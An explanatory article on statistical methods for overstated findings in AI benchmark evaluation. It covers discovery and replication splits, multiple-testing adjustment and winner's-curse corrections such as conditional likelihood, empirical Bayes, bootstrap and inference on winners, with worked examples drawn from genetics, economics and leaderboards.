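# Discovery and replication splits and winner's-curse corrections in AI evaluation

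## Why do findings picked from benchmark results tend to be overstated?

A result picked out of many because it looks striking is usually less striking than it looks. There are two statistical remedies for this. With a discovery and replication split, researchers search for findings in one part of their data and test them on the other. With a winner's-curse correction, they keep the data whole and shrink the picked estimate by a calculated amount. Geneticists have worked on both for years, but in the testing of large language models the problem remains "largely unexamined", according to *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026).

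Much of that testing uses benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that evaluators give to a model. An item is one question or task together with the rule for scoring the answer. If answers are either right or wrong, the model's score is the share of items it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. A slice is a subset of items that share some property, such as the long questions or the ones in Swahili.

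Every score contains some luck, because a different batch of similar questions would have produced a different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the items as a random draw from an endless, unseen population of questions. The standard error then measures how far a score typically lands from the score the model would get over that whole population. For right-or-wrong items it is

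√( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the observed score or error rate and n is the number of items. A model that errs on 30% of 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so here it runs from about 27% to 33%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If a model misses 21 of 50 long questions, its error rate on those 50 is 42%. The problem arises when the evaluator concludes that the model is weak on long questions in general, because that claim extends to questions the model hasn't been asked.

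### Claims that nobody planned to test

An evaluation normally begins with a planned question, such as whether a new model beats the old one. Once the answers are in, researchers sort them by topic, length, language or type of user, find a category with bad results, and report it. This finding is exploratory, because the researchers used the same data to form the claim and to measure it. A claim is confirmatory if the researchers fixed it and its test before they saw the data. They can prove this by preregistering, which means putting the plan on record in advance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, counts preregistration as best practice.

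Some AI papers now label each test as confirmatory or exploratory. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) lists six comparisons between models as confirmatory in its first round of data, and labels the pooled comparisons, the control checks and the tests of a warning as exploratory. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 42 exploratory tests and corrects for multiple testing across all 42. Readers of either paper can count the tests. Without such labels, a reader who sees a bad result can't tell how many results it was picked from.

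The same kind of search happens without slices when evaluators try several prompts or settings and keep the one that works best, or when developers compare many variants of a model. Miller describes a reporting culture in which "highest number is best" and the top score appears in bold, often with no check on whether its lead could be noise.

### Twenty equal slices

Suppose a model errs on 30% of 1,000 items, and the items are divided into 20 equally hard slices of 50. The model's true error rate is then 30% on every slice, so there are no real differences between slices to find.

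If a model's true error rate is 30% on all 20 slices, each slice of 50 items should show about 15 errors. The standard error is about 6.5 points, or roughly three errors, so plenty of slices will show 12 or 18. But an evaluator looking for weaknesses will pick the worst of the 20 slices, not a typical one. The largest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is about 1.87 on average, so the worst slice will sit about 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 12 points above the average, at 42% errors, or 21 out of 50. The best slice will look about 12 points easier than average for the same reason. The results will therefore show a gap of about 24 points between the best and worst slices, even though the model is equally good at all of them.

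Significance tests offer limited protection when many slices are tested. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance that 20 independent tests give no false alarms is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. A 5% test for excess errors flags a slice once it has 21 errors in 50, which is also the average error count of the worst slice.

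The bell curve is only an approximation for slices this small. In 100-question simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), intervals built this way and meant to capture the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. That is a reason to use better intervals on small slices, but even a perfectly calibrated interval for one slice would not make the 12-point result reliable, because it doesn't account for the other 19 slices.

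### False findings and exaggerated ones

The weakness in the example does not exist. Selection does a different kind of damage when the weakness is real.

Suppose the evaluator tests one slice of 50 items on which the model's true error rate is 35%, 5 points worse than its average of 30%. The test flags the slice only if the model makes at least 21 errors, which is an error rate at least 12 points worse than average and more than double the true gap. The probability of this is about 19%, which is the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. When the test does flag the slice, the model really is worse on it, but the reported gap averages about 15 points, three times the true gap. With 500 items in the slice, power rises to about 78% and the reported gap averages a little under 6 points, so most of the exaggeration came from low power.

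Geneticists met both problems on a far larger scale. A genome-wide association study often tests close to a million genetic variants for links with a trait such as height. In *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023) adopt a distinction from earlier work between ranking bias and threshold bias. Ranking bias comes from sorting many results and looking at the top of the list. Threshold bias comes from reporting only results that pass a cutoff, which in genetics is commonly a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

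Threshold bias would exaggerate the 35% slice even if the evaluator had planned and run only that one test, as long as a non-significant result would have gone unreported. Ranking bias affects even a leaderboard that prints every score and tests none for significance. Xu and colleagues point out that it distorts the whole list, inflating scores near the top and deflating those near the bottom. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the leading score is inflated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 new records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. Many evaluation reports will have both biases, because the evaluator flags every significant result and then leads with the worst one.

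### Oil leases and the optimizer's curse

"Winner's curse" now covers the average overstatement from either source, but the phrase began in the oil business. Ed Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that in the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company overbid at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico and won virtually everything it bid on. Capen and two colleagues, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, published their explanation in 1971, in the article where the phrase first appeared. Some companies estimate a tract's value too high and others too low, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. The winning estimates will therefore be too high even if the estimates are right on average.

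Thaler (1988) notes in *The Winner's Curse* that the winner of an auction can either lose money or gain less than they estimated. Only the second applies to benchmarks. He also describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The average winning bid was $10.01, so winners overpaid on average, even though the students' average estimate was only $5.13.

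Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that a winner's curse can arise without competing bidders. A decision-maker estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repetitions, the decision-maker should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate, because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose errors happened to point upward. Picking the best prompt, the top model or the worst slice is the same kind of choice. Careful scoring therefore doesn't prevent overstated findings, which can occur even when there is nothing wrong with any single score.

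### What makes the overstatement larger or smaller

When all the candidates are truly equal and their luck is independent, the expected overstatement of the top one is the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows that this multiplier grows slowly, no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 50 items in each slice, going from 20 slices to 100 raises the multiplier from 1.87 to 2.51 and the worst slice's apparent excess from 12 points to 16. With 1,000 slices, the excess would still be only about 21 points.

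That sounds reassuring, but it assumes that new slices bring new items with them. Usually the benchmark has a fixed size and a finer search means smaller slices. For the model with 30% errors on 1,000 items, all slices again being equally hard, the arithmetic goes like this:

| Slices | Items in each | Standard error (points) | Expected maximum (standard errors) | Apparent excess of the worst slice (points) |
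|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 | 1.16 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.6 | 1.54 | 7 |
| 20 | 50 | 6.5 | 1.87 | 12 |
| 50 | 20 | 10.2 | 2.25 | 23 |
| 100 | 10 | 14.5 | 2.51 | 36 |

The correction should count every slice the evaluator looked at, including those left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model scores, applies the same rule to rankings. Nine models make 36 pairs, and the library corrects for all 36 even when only the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking are of interest. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, three of those eight gaps were not significant after the correction.

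Adding items to each slice reliably reduces the overstatement, but it takes many of them. The overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the slices to 200 items each would halve it from 12 points to 6. Getting below 2 points would take about 1,800 items per slice, or more than 36,000 altogether. Asking the model the same questions again is easier, but it averages out only the randomness in the model's answers, not the randomness in which questions ended up in the slice. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance.

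Real differences between the slices make the overstatement smaller. If one slice is far harder than the others, it will come out worst whether or not noise inflates its error rate. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that when three options are truly equal, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 when their true values lie one standard error apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three standard errors apart. (The 2006 article gives 0.22 at one standard error because of a mistake in the simulation.) De la Pena and colleagues prove that equality is the worst case in general, so the 12 points in the example is roughly the most that ranking alone could add to a slice table of that shape. The evaluator does not know how far apart the true error rates are, so any correction has to estimate it.

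Correlation between results can increase or reduce the overstatement. Slices with no items in common have independent chance errors, but 20 prompts tested on the same 50 items share much of their error. If those items happen to be hard, all 20 scores drop together, which doesn't change which prompt ranks first. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.5), and 12 points becomes about 8.6. Miller expects some positive correlation whenever models answer the same questions, even if the models are unrelated.

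Correlation among the items inside a slice has the opposite effect. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages, so the simple formula makes the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found the proper standard error was three times the simple one. In the 20-slice example, clustering that doubled the standard error would raise the 12 points to 24.

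## How does a discovery and replication split work, and what does it cost?

The most direct way to find out how much of a striking result was luck is to measure it again on items that weren't used to choose it. An evaluator without fresh items can set aside part of the benchmark (the replication split) before searching the rest (the discovery split) for striking results. The usual reference for the method is a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox, although Vovk (2020) notes in *A note on data splitting with e-values* that Cox was calling it well known by 1977.

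The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the items at random before anyone has seen a result. If some categories obviously matter, such as language or topic, divide each one separately so that both parts contain enough of it.
2. Search the discovery split in any way at all. Sort it, plot it, read the transcripts, try forty definitions of "long question" and keep the best one.
3. Write down the claims worth testing. Each needs an exact definition of the slice, a comparison group, a direction (more errors or fewer) and a rule for what counts as a pass.
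4. Run those tests and no others on the replication split, and report every outcome, including the failures.

Fafchamps and Labonne (2016), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference about Causal Effects*, suggest a stricter version for economics. A third party divides the data, scrambles the identifiers and keeps the replication half. The researchers can then revise their analysis of the first half as often as they like, including in response to seminar audiences and referees. The journal accepts the paper based on the agreed method, and no one runs that method on the replication half until then. The published article contains only the results from the replication half.

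An evaluator has to be able to apply the slice definition in step 3 to the replication items without looking at their scores. "Questions over 200 words" is fine. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), a review of the current theory, describes a case where this goes wrong. Biologists often group cells by their gene activity and then test whether the same genes differ between the groups. Splitting the cells doesn't help, because the biologist can only assign the held-back cells to groups by using the measurements that the test needs. An evaluator who clustered items by how the model got them wrong would have the same problem, but clustering them by the wording of the questions would avoid it.

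### Why the replication estimate is unbiased

Suppose the evaluator picks slice j because it came out worst in the discovery split. Let p_j be its true error rate, D_j its observed rate in the discovery split and R_j its observed rate in the replication split. On average,

E[ D_j | j was picked ] > p_j, but E[ R_j | j was picked ] = p_j.

D_j is too high because bad luck on the discovery items helped get the slice picked. Luck on the replication items is independent of everything in the discovery split, including the choice of slice. R_j therefore behaves as it would have if the evaluator had planned to test slice j from the start, and the ordinary interval and p-value are valid. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this holds for any search, even an improvised one that nobody recorded. It requires the two splits to be independent, and near-duplicate questions across them can break that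 independence.

### Adjusting only for the claims carried forward

An evaluator who tests several claims on the replication split still needs to adjust for multiple testing. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests and so keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Testing all 20 slices on the whole benchmark would require p-values below 0.0025. If only three slices go forward to replication, the threshold there is 0.0167. The correction doesn't need to count the other 17 because they aren't tested on the replication split and so can't produce a false confirmation.

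Fafchamps and Labonne consider a case with 100 hypotheses, only one of which is true. If the researcher tests them all on the full sample at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 0.994. If a claim must be significant in both halves of the sample, each false hypothesis passes with probability 0.05 × 0.05, and the chance of at least one false finding falls to 0.219. Requiring the same direction in both halves would roughly halve that chance. A Bonferroni correction for the surviving claims lowers it below 5%.

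A Bonferroni correction for all 100 tests on the undivided data would also take the chance of any false positive below 5%, and if power is the only concern, this is often better than splitting. Cox considered several groups, only one of which has a real effect. The analyst picks the most promising group on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. With ten groups and a real effect four standard errors in size, a split that used 40% of the data for picking found and confirmed the right group 79% of the time at the 10% significance level, compared with 95% for a test on all the data that allowed for the picking. At the 1% level, the figures were 64% and 82%. Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80%, which is good for such a simple method.

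An evaluator who checks only 20 slices, all fixed in advance, will detect more effects by keeping the benchmark whole and correcting for 20 tests than by splitting it. The correction only works if the count includes every test run, and Fafchamps and Labonne doubt that most researchers can credibly keep track. The correction also does not reduce the inflation in the estimate.

The corrected intervals can be less reliable when the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which the best candidate's true value was four standard errors above the rest, and built 90% intervals with a Bonferroni correction. The winner's interval contained its true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. Splitting avoids this problem because its guarantee holds whichever candidate wins.

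### The cost in items

Splitting the 1,000-item benchmark evenly leaves 25 items per slice in each half, which raises the standard error for a slice from 6.5 points to about 9.2. This makes both discovery and replication less reliable. When all 20 slices are equally hard, the unluckiest one in the discovery split looks about 17 points worse than average, compared with 12 without the split. Its replication estimate will center on the true 30%, but any single replication could easily come out at 21% or 39%.

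Suppose one slice really is harder, with a true error rate of 40%. A 5% test for excess errors on 25 items requires at least 12 errors, which the slice will produce only 27% of the time. A test on all 50 items would have had 44% power. If the slice also needs at least 12 errors in the discovery split to advance to replication, its chance of passing both tests is about 7%.

To confirm a difference between 30% and 40% with 80% power, the evaluator needs roughly

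n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 350

items in each of the two groups, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. All 350 have to be in the replication split, so with an even division the slice needs about 700 altogether. If the comparison group is the rest of a very large benchmark, its error rate is almost exactly known and the slice needs a little under 200 replication items. If five claims go forward and share a Bonferroni correction, the figure of 350 rises to about 530.

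Many benchmarks are too small to split this way. Half of SWE-bench Verified, for example, would give two groups of at most 125 tasks, and the power to confirm a 10-point difference like this one would be under 40%.

It is safer to plan the replication around the smallest difference that would matter than around the effect seen in discovery, which is inflated. Suppose the slice with a true rate of 40% happened to show 47%. A replication planned to detect a 17-point gap, when the true gap is 10 points, would use about 125 items per group, and its real power would again be under 40%. Forde and colleagues describe the same mistake in genetics, where Garner attributed failed replications to sample sizes based on inflated estimates.

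### What counts as a pass?

Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, found that genetics papers define replication in several ways. They apply two common definitions: a p-value below 0.05, and a p-value below a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of claims the paper tried to replicate.

The choice of rule matters a lot when slices are small. The table shows how often a slice would pass each of four rules, assuming that the benchmark's average error rate is known to be 30% and that only one claim goes forward to replication.

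| Pass rule | True rate 30%, 25 items | True rate 40%, 25 items | True rate 30%, 350 items | True rate 40%, 350 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign (more errors than average) | 49% | 85% | 48% | over 99% |
| Significant at 5% in the predicted direction | 4% | 27% | 5% | 99% |
| Observed gap of at least 10 points | 19% | 58% | under 1% | 52% |
| 95% interval for the gap excludes zero | 2% | 15% | 2% | 97% |

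The same-sign rule is close to useless for a single claim, since about half of false findings pass it by chance. It is more informative for a batch of claims. If 18 of 20 keep their sign, most of them are probably not pure noise.

Requiring a minimum effect guards against findings that are real but trivial. With 5,000 items, a slice only one point worse than average would pass the significance rule nearly half the time. But setting the minimum as high as the true effect is a bad idea, because the estimate falls below the truth about as often as above it. With a 10-point minimum, the slice with a true 10-point gap passes only 52% of the time, even with 350 items. The evaluator could instead require significance plus an observed gap of 5 points. Requiring the whole interval to lie beyond 5 points would be much more convincing, but this slice would need more than 700 items to pass with 80% power.

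The interval rule is a stricter significance test, equivalent to a 2.5% test in the predicted direction. Readers can also see from the interval how large the weakness might be. The two rules are compatible, because an evaluator can use an adjusted significance test to decide and still report the interval.

Reporting an interval is even more important when a replication fails. Fafchamps and Labonne distinguish a null result with a large standard error, which is inconclusive, from an estimate near zero with a small standard error, which can rule out any effect large enough to matter. With 25 items, a true 10-point weakness fails the significance test 73% of the time, so a failed test is poor evidence that the model doesn't have the weakness.

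### How much data should go to each part?

A larger discovery split makes the evaluator more likely to pick a real weakness but leaves less data to confirm it. In Cox's example with ten groups, power at the 10% level was 60% when 20% of the data was used for picking, 79% when 40% was used, and 82% when 60% was used. At the 1% level, 40% gave the most power of the three, because a stricter test needs more data. Fafchamps and Labonne compared even splits with 30/70 and 70/30 splits and found that the even split had the most power at every sample size they tried. When they relaxed the discovery threshold from 5% to 10% to let more claims through, power fell slightly because the extra false claims made the correction in the replication half more severe.

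Splitting the items in half is a reasonable default, but an evaluator who can write new items would do better to use the whole existing benchmark for discovery and write replication items only for the slices that look bad. Writing 350 items for one slice is a lot of work, but far less than writing 350 for each of the 20 slices. Geneticists adopted staged designs for the same reason. They measured many genetic markers in some participants, then only the promising markers in the rest.

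### Should the final analysis use both parts?

*Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) recommends that geneticists analyze the discovery and replication data together in all two-stage studies, rather than ignore the discovery data at the end, particularly when at least 30% of the participants are in the first stage. In the paper's two-stage designs, joint analysis almost always gave more power than requiring significance in the second stage alone, even though it had to use a stricter significance level. This held even when the effect differed in size between the stages.

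Pooling the two splits includes the inflated discovery estimate in the result. If the unluckiest of 20 equal slices shows 47% errors in discovery and 30% in replication, the pooled figure is about 38.5%, an apparent weakness of 8 or 9 points where none exists. Palmer and Pe'er accept that joint analysis has the most power but object that it brings more false positives as well as biased estimates. A suitably strict significance level can deal with the false positives but not the bias, so an evaluator who uses joint analysis to decide whether a weakness exists should still take its size from the replication split.

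An analyst can use both parts without the bias. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, adjust the combined estimate to account for the first stage selecting results by rank and significance. The adjusted estimate is unbiased and more precise than the replication estimate alone. Robertson, Prevost and Bowden (2016), in *Accounting for selection and correlation*, extend the approach to candidates with correlated errors, such as 20 prompts tested on the same questions. The analyst has to know the selection rule and, for the extension, the correlations.

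### Splitting more than once

Cox noted that random splitting can lead two people to different answers even when they analyze the same data by the same method. Vovk simulated ten datasets from Cox's example and split each one 100 times. When the real effect was moderate, whether the result was significant depended heavily on the split. A dishonest evaluator could therefore keep redrawing the split until the finding passes. Fixing and publishing the random seed before the search prevents this, but the resulting split may still be unlucky.

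Averaging over many splits makes the answer more stable. The analyst can take the median or mean of the p-values, but must double it to keep the test valid. Vovk prefers e-values, a different measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no effect. An e-value of 10 corresponds very roughly to a p-value of 0.01. The average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, so it needs no doubling. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) lists stability alongside data splitting as a practical check on discoveries. Repeated splits are a simple way to check stability. If a different slice comes out worst every time, none of them is a convincing weakness.

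In cross-fitting, the evaluator searches half A and tests on half B, then does the reverse, so every item is used in a test. But the two searches may pick different slices, and then the average result measures how well the search method works, not how bad any particular slice is. If the evaluator reports a slice only when both searches pick it, the bias returns, because both halves were used to choose it. The searches also need to be automatic, because a person who has read half A can't then search half B and treat half A as unseen.

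### Thinning, fission and other ways to divide the information

Splitting needs item-level results. If a leaderboard publishes one score per model, there is nothing to divide. Data thinning gets around this by adding random noise to the score and dividing the score itself. For a score Y with a normal distribution and known variance σ², the analyst draws noise ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², then computes

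Y_sel = εY + ζ and Y_inf = Y − Y_sel.

The two pieces, Y_sel and Y_inf, are independent. The analyst picks the winner using Y_sel and estimates its true score as Y_inf divided by (1 − ε). The fraction ε works like the share of items used for discovery in an item split. For a 50-item slice with a standard error of 6.5 points, setting ε to one half gives an estimate with a standard error of 9.2 points, the same as dividing the items evenly.

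Thinning therefore saves no information. It also depends on the assumed distribution being right. Neufeld and colleagues tried two kinds of thinning on cells of a single type, where they should have found little, and still got too many small p-values, probably because the assumptions were off. An evaluator also can't thin a single right-or-wrong outcome. They can thin the total number of errors in a slice, but that amounts to splitting the slice's items at random into two groups.

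Data fission doesn't require the two pieces to be independent, so it can handle yes-or-no outcomes. One version flips each recorded answer with a known probability. The analyst searches the scrambled answers, then studies the true ones, adjusting for what the scrambled answers already revealed. As with thinning, the analyst can use any kind of search. But the final calculation is hard, and standard software can't do it. The analyst also has less control over how much information goes to each stage.

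Data carving confines the search to one part of the data, as an ordinary split does, but the final analysis uses all the data and corrects for the selection. It is strictly more powerful than splitting. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses all the data at both stages and randomizes the choice of winner. Each candidate's chance of selection rises exponentially with its score, so the top scorer usually wins but a close runner-up sometimes does. The analyst knows these chances exactly and can therefore correct for the selection. In a simulation, this method picked winners almost as good as those from a plain ranking of the full data, while half-sample splitting picked noticeably worse ones. The paper's applications include leaderboards.

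Carving and randomized selection both require the analyst to write down the selection rule. This is easy if the rule was "take the top score", but it cannot be done if an evaluator read transcripts until something looked wrong, because nobody can calculate how likely the evaluator was to have noticed something else.

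## How do winner's-curse corrections work without new data?

An evaluator who has already searched the whole benchmark has no unused items left for replication, and writing new ones may be too slow or expensive. The remaining option is to estimate how much of the result came from selection and subtract it. Most methods for this use z-scores. A slice with an error rate 15 points above average and a standard error of 6.5 points has z = 15 / 6.5 ≈ 2.3. Let μ be the true gap, also measured in standard errors. Without selection, z would follow a bell curve centered on μ with a standard deviation of 1, so it would be an unbiased estimate of μ. Selection makes z too high on average, and the methods differ in how they lower it.

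### Conditional likelihood

Suppose the evaluator reports a slice only when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. A reader who sees z = 2.3 knows that a less extreme result would have gone unreported. Conditional likelihood takes this into account by looking for the value of μ that makes 2.3 most probable among results that pass the cutoff. That means maximizing

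L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [ Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c) ],

where c is the cutoff, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. The top of the fraction is the ordinary likelihood of z. The bottom is the test's power for a slice with true gap μ. Dividing by the power favors small values of μ, because a slice with a small true gap rarely passes, and when it does it usually lands just beyond the cutoff. For z = 2.3 and c = 1.96, the maximum is at μ ≈ 0.74, so the 15-point gap shrinks to about 5 points.

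The corrected gap depends heavily on both the cutoff and z. If the evaluator had tested only for excess errors, the 5% cutoff would be 1.645 and the same 15 points would shrink to about 8. With the 1.96 cutoff, the correction reduces the apparent gap from 16 points to 7 for a slice with 23 errors in 50, and from 18 points to 13 for a slice with 24. One more error nearly doubles the corrected gap, so it is hard to put much faith in either estimate.

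Forde and colleagues describe two variants meant to help with this. One uses the average of μ weighted by L(μ) instead of the value where L(μ) peaks, and the other uses the midpoint of those two values. Both still treat each result in isolation, so the method corrects for threshold bias but not for ranking bias. The calculation for one slice is the same whether the evaluator looked at 20 slices or 2,000, unless the cutoff accounts for the number of slices.

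It also cannot correct results that missed the cutoff. Zhou and Wright (2015), in *The projack*, give the example of ten genetic variants from a study of psoriasis, a skin disease. Only two passed a cutoff that adjusted for the number of variants tested, so a correction based on that cutoff would not apply to the other eight, most of which were also overstated. One variant near the gene *IL23R* had an odds ratio of 1.35 in the original study and 1.13 in a larger replication, where 1 means no effect. The strongest variant's odds ratio fell only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.64. A good correction should likewise make large reductions to marginal results and small ones to results far ahead of the rest.

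### Shrinking toward the other results

Empirical Bayes methods use the other results to decide how much to trust the most extreme ones. If the error rates on 20 slices vary no more than chance would produce, the worst slice's high error rate is probably due to chance. If they vary much more than that, the worst slice is probably hard.

In the simplest version, the true gaps follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The best estimate for a slice with standard error s is then

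corrected gap = observed gap × τ² / (τ² + s²).

With τ = 4 points and s = 6.5 points, the multiplier is 16 / (16 + 42) ≈ 0.28, so a 12-point excess shrinks to about 3.3 points. If τ were zero, as in the original example with 20 equally hard slices, the excess would shrink to zero.

True effects often don't follow a bell curve. Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956, avoids having to assume any particular shape for them:

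E(μ | z) = z + d/dz log p(z).

Here p(z) is the distribution of all the observed z-scores, and the added term is the slope of its logarithm. Large z-scores are usually rarer than moderate ones, so the slope is negative on the right-hand side of the distribution, which lowers the estimate. A result at 2.3 is more likely to be a smaller effect with good luck than a larger effect with bad luck, because there are more smaller effects. If p(z) is a bell curve centered on zero, the formula reduces to the simple version above. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), by the statistician Bradley Efron, examines the formula's merits and limits as a correction for selection.

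The formula doesn't use a cutoff, so the corrected estimate is the same whether the evaluator reported the slice because it was significant or because it was the worst. But the analyst has to estimate p(z). In the version that Forde and colleagues test, the analyst counts the z-scores in each of many narrow ranges and fits a smooth curve to the counts. The most interesting results are in the tails, where there are few z-scores to fit, so the estimated slope there could be badly wrong.

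Efron notes that empirical Bayes needs large numbers of parallel problems. Geneticists have a million variants, but an evaluator may have 20 slices. Even the simple version is unreliable with so few. An analyst would estimate τ² by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of the 20 observed rates. When τ is really 4 points, this estimate is zero or negative about one time in five, and the correction then erases every difference between slices. About one time in ten, the estimated τ is so large that the 12-point excess shrinks only to about 6 points.

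Shrinkage can also understate a genuine outlier. With τ = 4, a slice that is truly 20 points worse than average, and is measured as such, would be estimated at only 5.5 points worse. This is especially worrying if the slice measures a hazard.

A shortcut called FDR inverse quantile transformation avoids the curve fitting. The analyst adjusts each p-value to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported, and then converts the adjusted p-value back into a z-score. For the slice with z = 2.3, the two-sided p-value is about 0.021. If that is by far the smallest of the 20 p-values, the adjusted value is 20 times larger, about 0.43, which converts to z ≈ 0.79 and a gap of about 5 points. A 12-point excess would shrink to zero. The method is based on an analogy between adjusting p-values and shrinking effects, but it works surprisingly well on genetic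 data.

### Replaying the selection

The bootstrap estimates the overstatement by running the selection again on simulated data. Forde and colleagues propose a version that needs only the estimates and their standard errors. For the 20 slices, it would go like this:

1. Treat the observed error rates as if they were the true ones.
2. Draw a new error rate for each slice by adding random noise of the right size.
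3. Find the slice that is now worst, and record how far its new rate exceeds its original rate.
4. Subtract that excess from the observed rate of the actual worst slice.

The analyst does the same for each remaining slice in order, starting with the second-worst. With enough candidates, one simulated dataset is enough, because a smooth curve through the results averages out the noise. With 20 slices, repeating the simulation many times would be better. An analyst with item-level results can resample the items instead, which preserves any correlation between slices or prompts. Xu and colleagues apply this kind of correction to leaderboards.

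Step 1 is the weak point because observed error rates contain noise, which makes them more spread out than the true ones. The gap between the worst slice and the others is therefore too large in the simulation, and selection causes less bias there than it did in the real evaluation. When all 20 slices have the same true error rate, this bootstrap removes on average about 8.6 of the 12 points and leaves about 3.5.

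Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain why this problem doesn't go away with more data. The maximum of two numbers has a kink where they are equal, and the ordinary bootstrap isn't reliable there. Statisticians have proposed repairs such as drawing smaller resamples or treating two candidates as tied when their scores are close. Each adds a setting that the analyst has to choose, and in the paper's simulations, resamples that were too small made the correction overshoot.

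Zhou and Wright's method, which avoids treating the estimates as true, divides the data into five or ten parts, ranks the candidates on all but one part, and measures the top candidate on the remaining part. It repeats this for every part and for many random divisions, then averages the results. As with cross-fitting, different candidates may come first in different rounds, so the average may not describe the slice the evaluator wants to report.

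### Intervals for the winner

A corrected estimate of 3 points isn't much use if the truth could easily be −10 or 15. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023; *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024) provides intervals as well as estimates for the top-ranked option.

The conditional method uses the fact that the winner must have beaten the runner-up. If the worst slice has 42% errors and the next-worst has 38%, the worst slice could not have won with less than 38%. Its observed error rate therefore follows a bell curve with everything below 38% cut off. The corrected estimate is the true rate at which 42% would be the median of that cut-off curve, so the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The ends of the interval are the true rates at which 42% would be the curve's 2.5% and 97.5% points.

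A simpler approach, called projection, widens the ordinary intervals until all 20 cover their true rates at once with 95% probability. The winner is one of the 20, so its interval covers its true rate with at least that probability. The hybrid method applies the conditional method but restricts the true value to a slightly wider projection interval. The table gives the results for the 42% slice in points above the 30% average, which is treated as known.

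| Method | Estimated excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12 | −1 to 25 |
| Conditional | 7 | −28 to 24 |
| Projection | 12 | −8 to 32 |
| Hybrid | 7 | −11 to 24 |

The conditional interval is so wide because the runner-up is close. A result just above the point where the curve is cut off suggests that the true value is low but gives little information about how low. If the runner-up had 34% errors instead of 38%, the corrected excess would be about 11 points and the correction would hardly matter.

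The conditional interval is wider, but its 95% guarantee holds for each possible winner separately, while the hybrid interval's holds only on average over the candidates that might win. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless the user has a specific reason to want the stronger guarantee. They applied both methods to neighborhoods in the 50 largest US commuting zones, selected for how much children who grow up there earn as adults. Without correction, the selected neighborhoods came out 12.25 percentile points better than a typical neighborhood where families with housing vouchers lived, with an average interval width of 1.13 points. The hybrid estimate was 10.27 points, with an average width of 3.58, and the conditional estimate was 8.19 points, with an average width of 21.46.

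The usual version of empirical Bayes assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, which fitted the neighborhoods in the same data imperfectly. In simulations based on those data, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the commuting zone. Shrinkage can make point estimates more accurate even when the assumed curve is wrong, but that does not make the intervals reliable.

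Their other example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites in the 1980s. One site, in San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the effects elsewhere were small. The Department of Labor then tried the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. This looks like a textbook winner's curse, but the corrected estimates for San Jose differ from the original by at most $3, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites. The analysis rejects the idea that the program had the same effect in both studies. (The original standard errors were lost, so the economists had to reconstruct them.)

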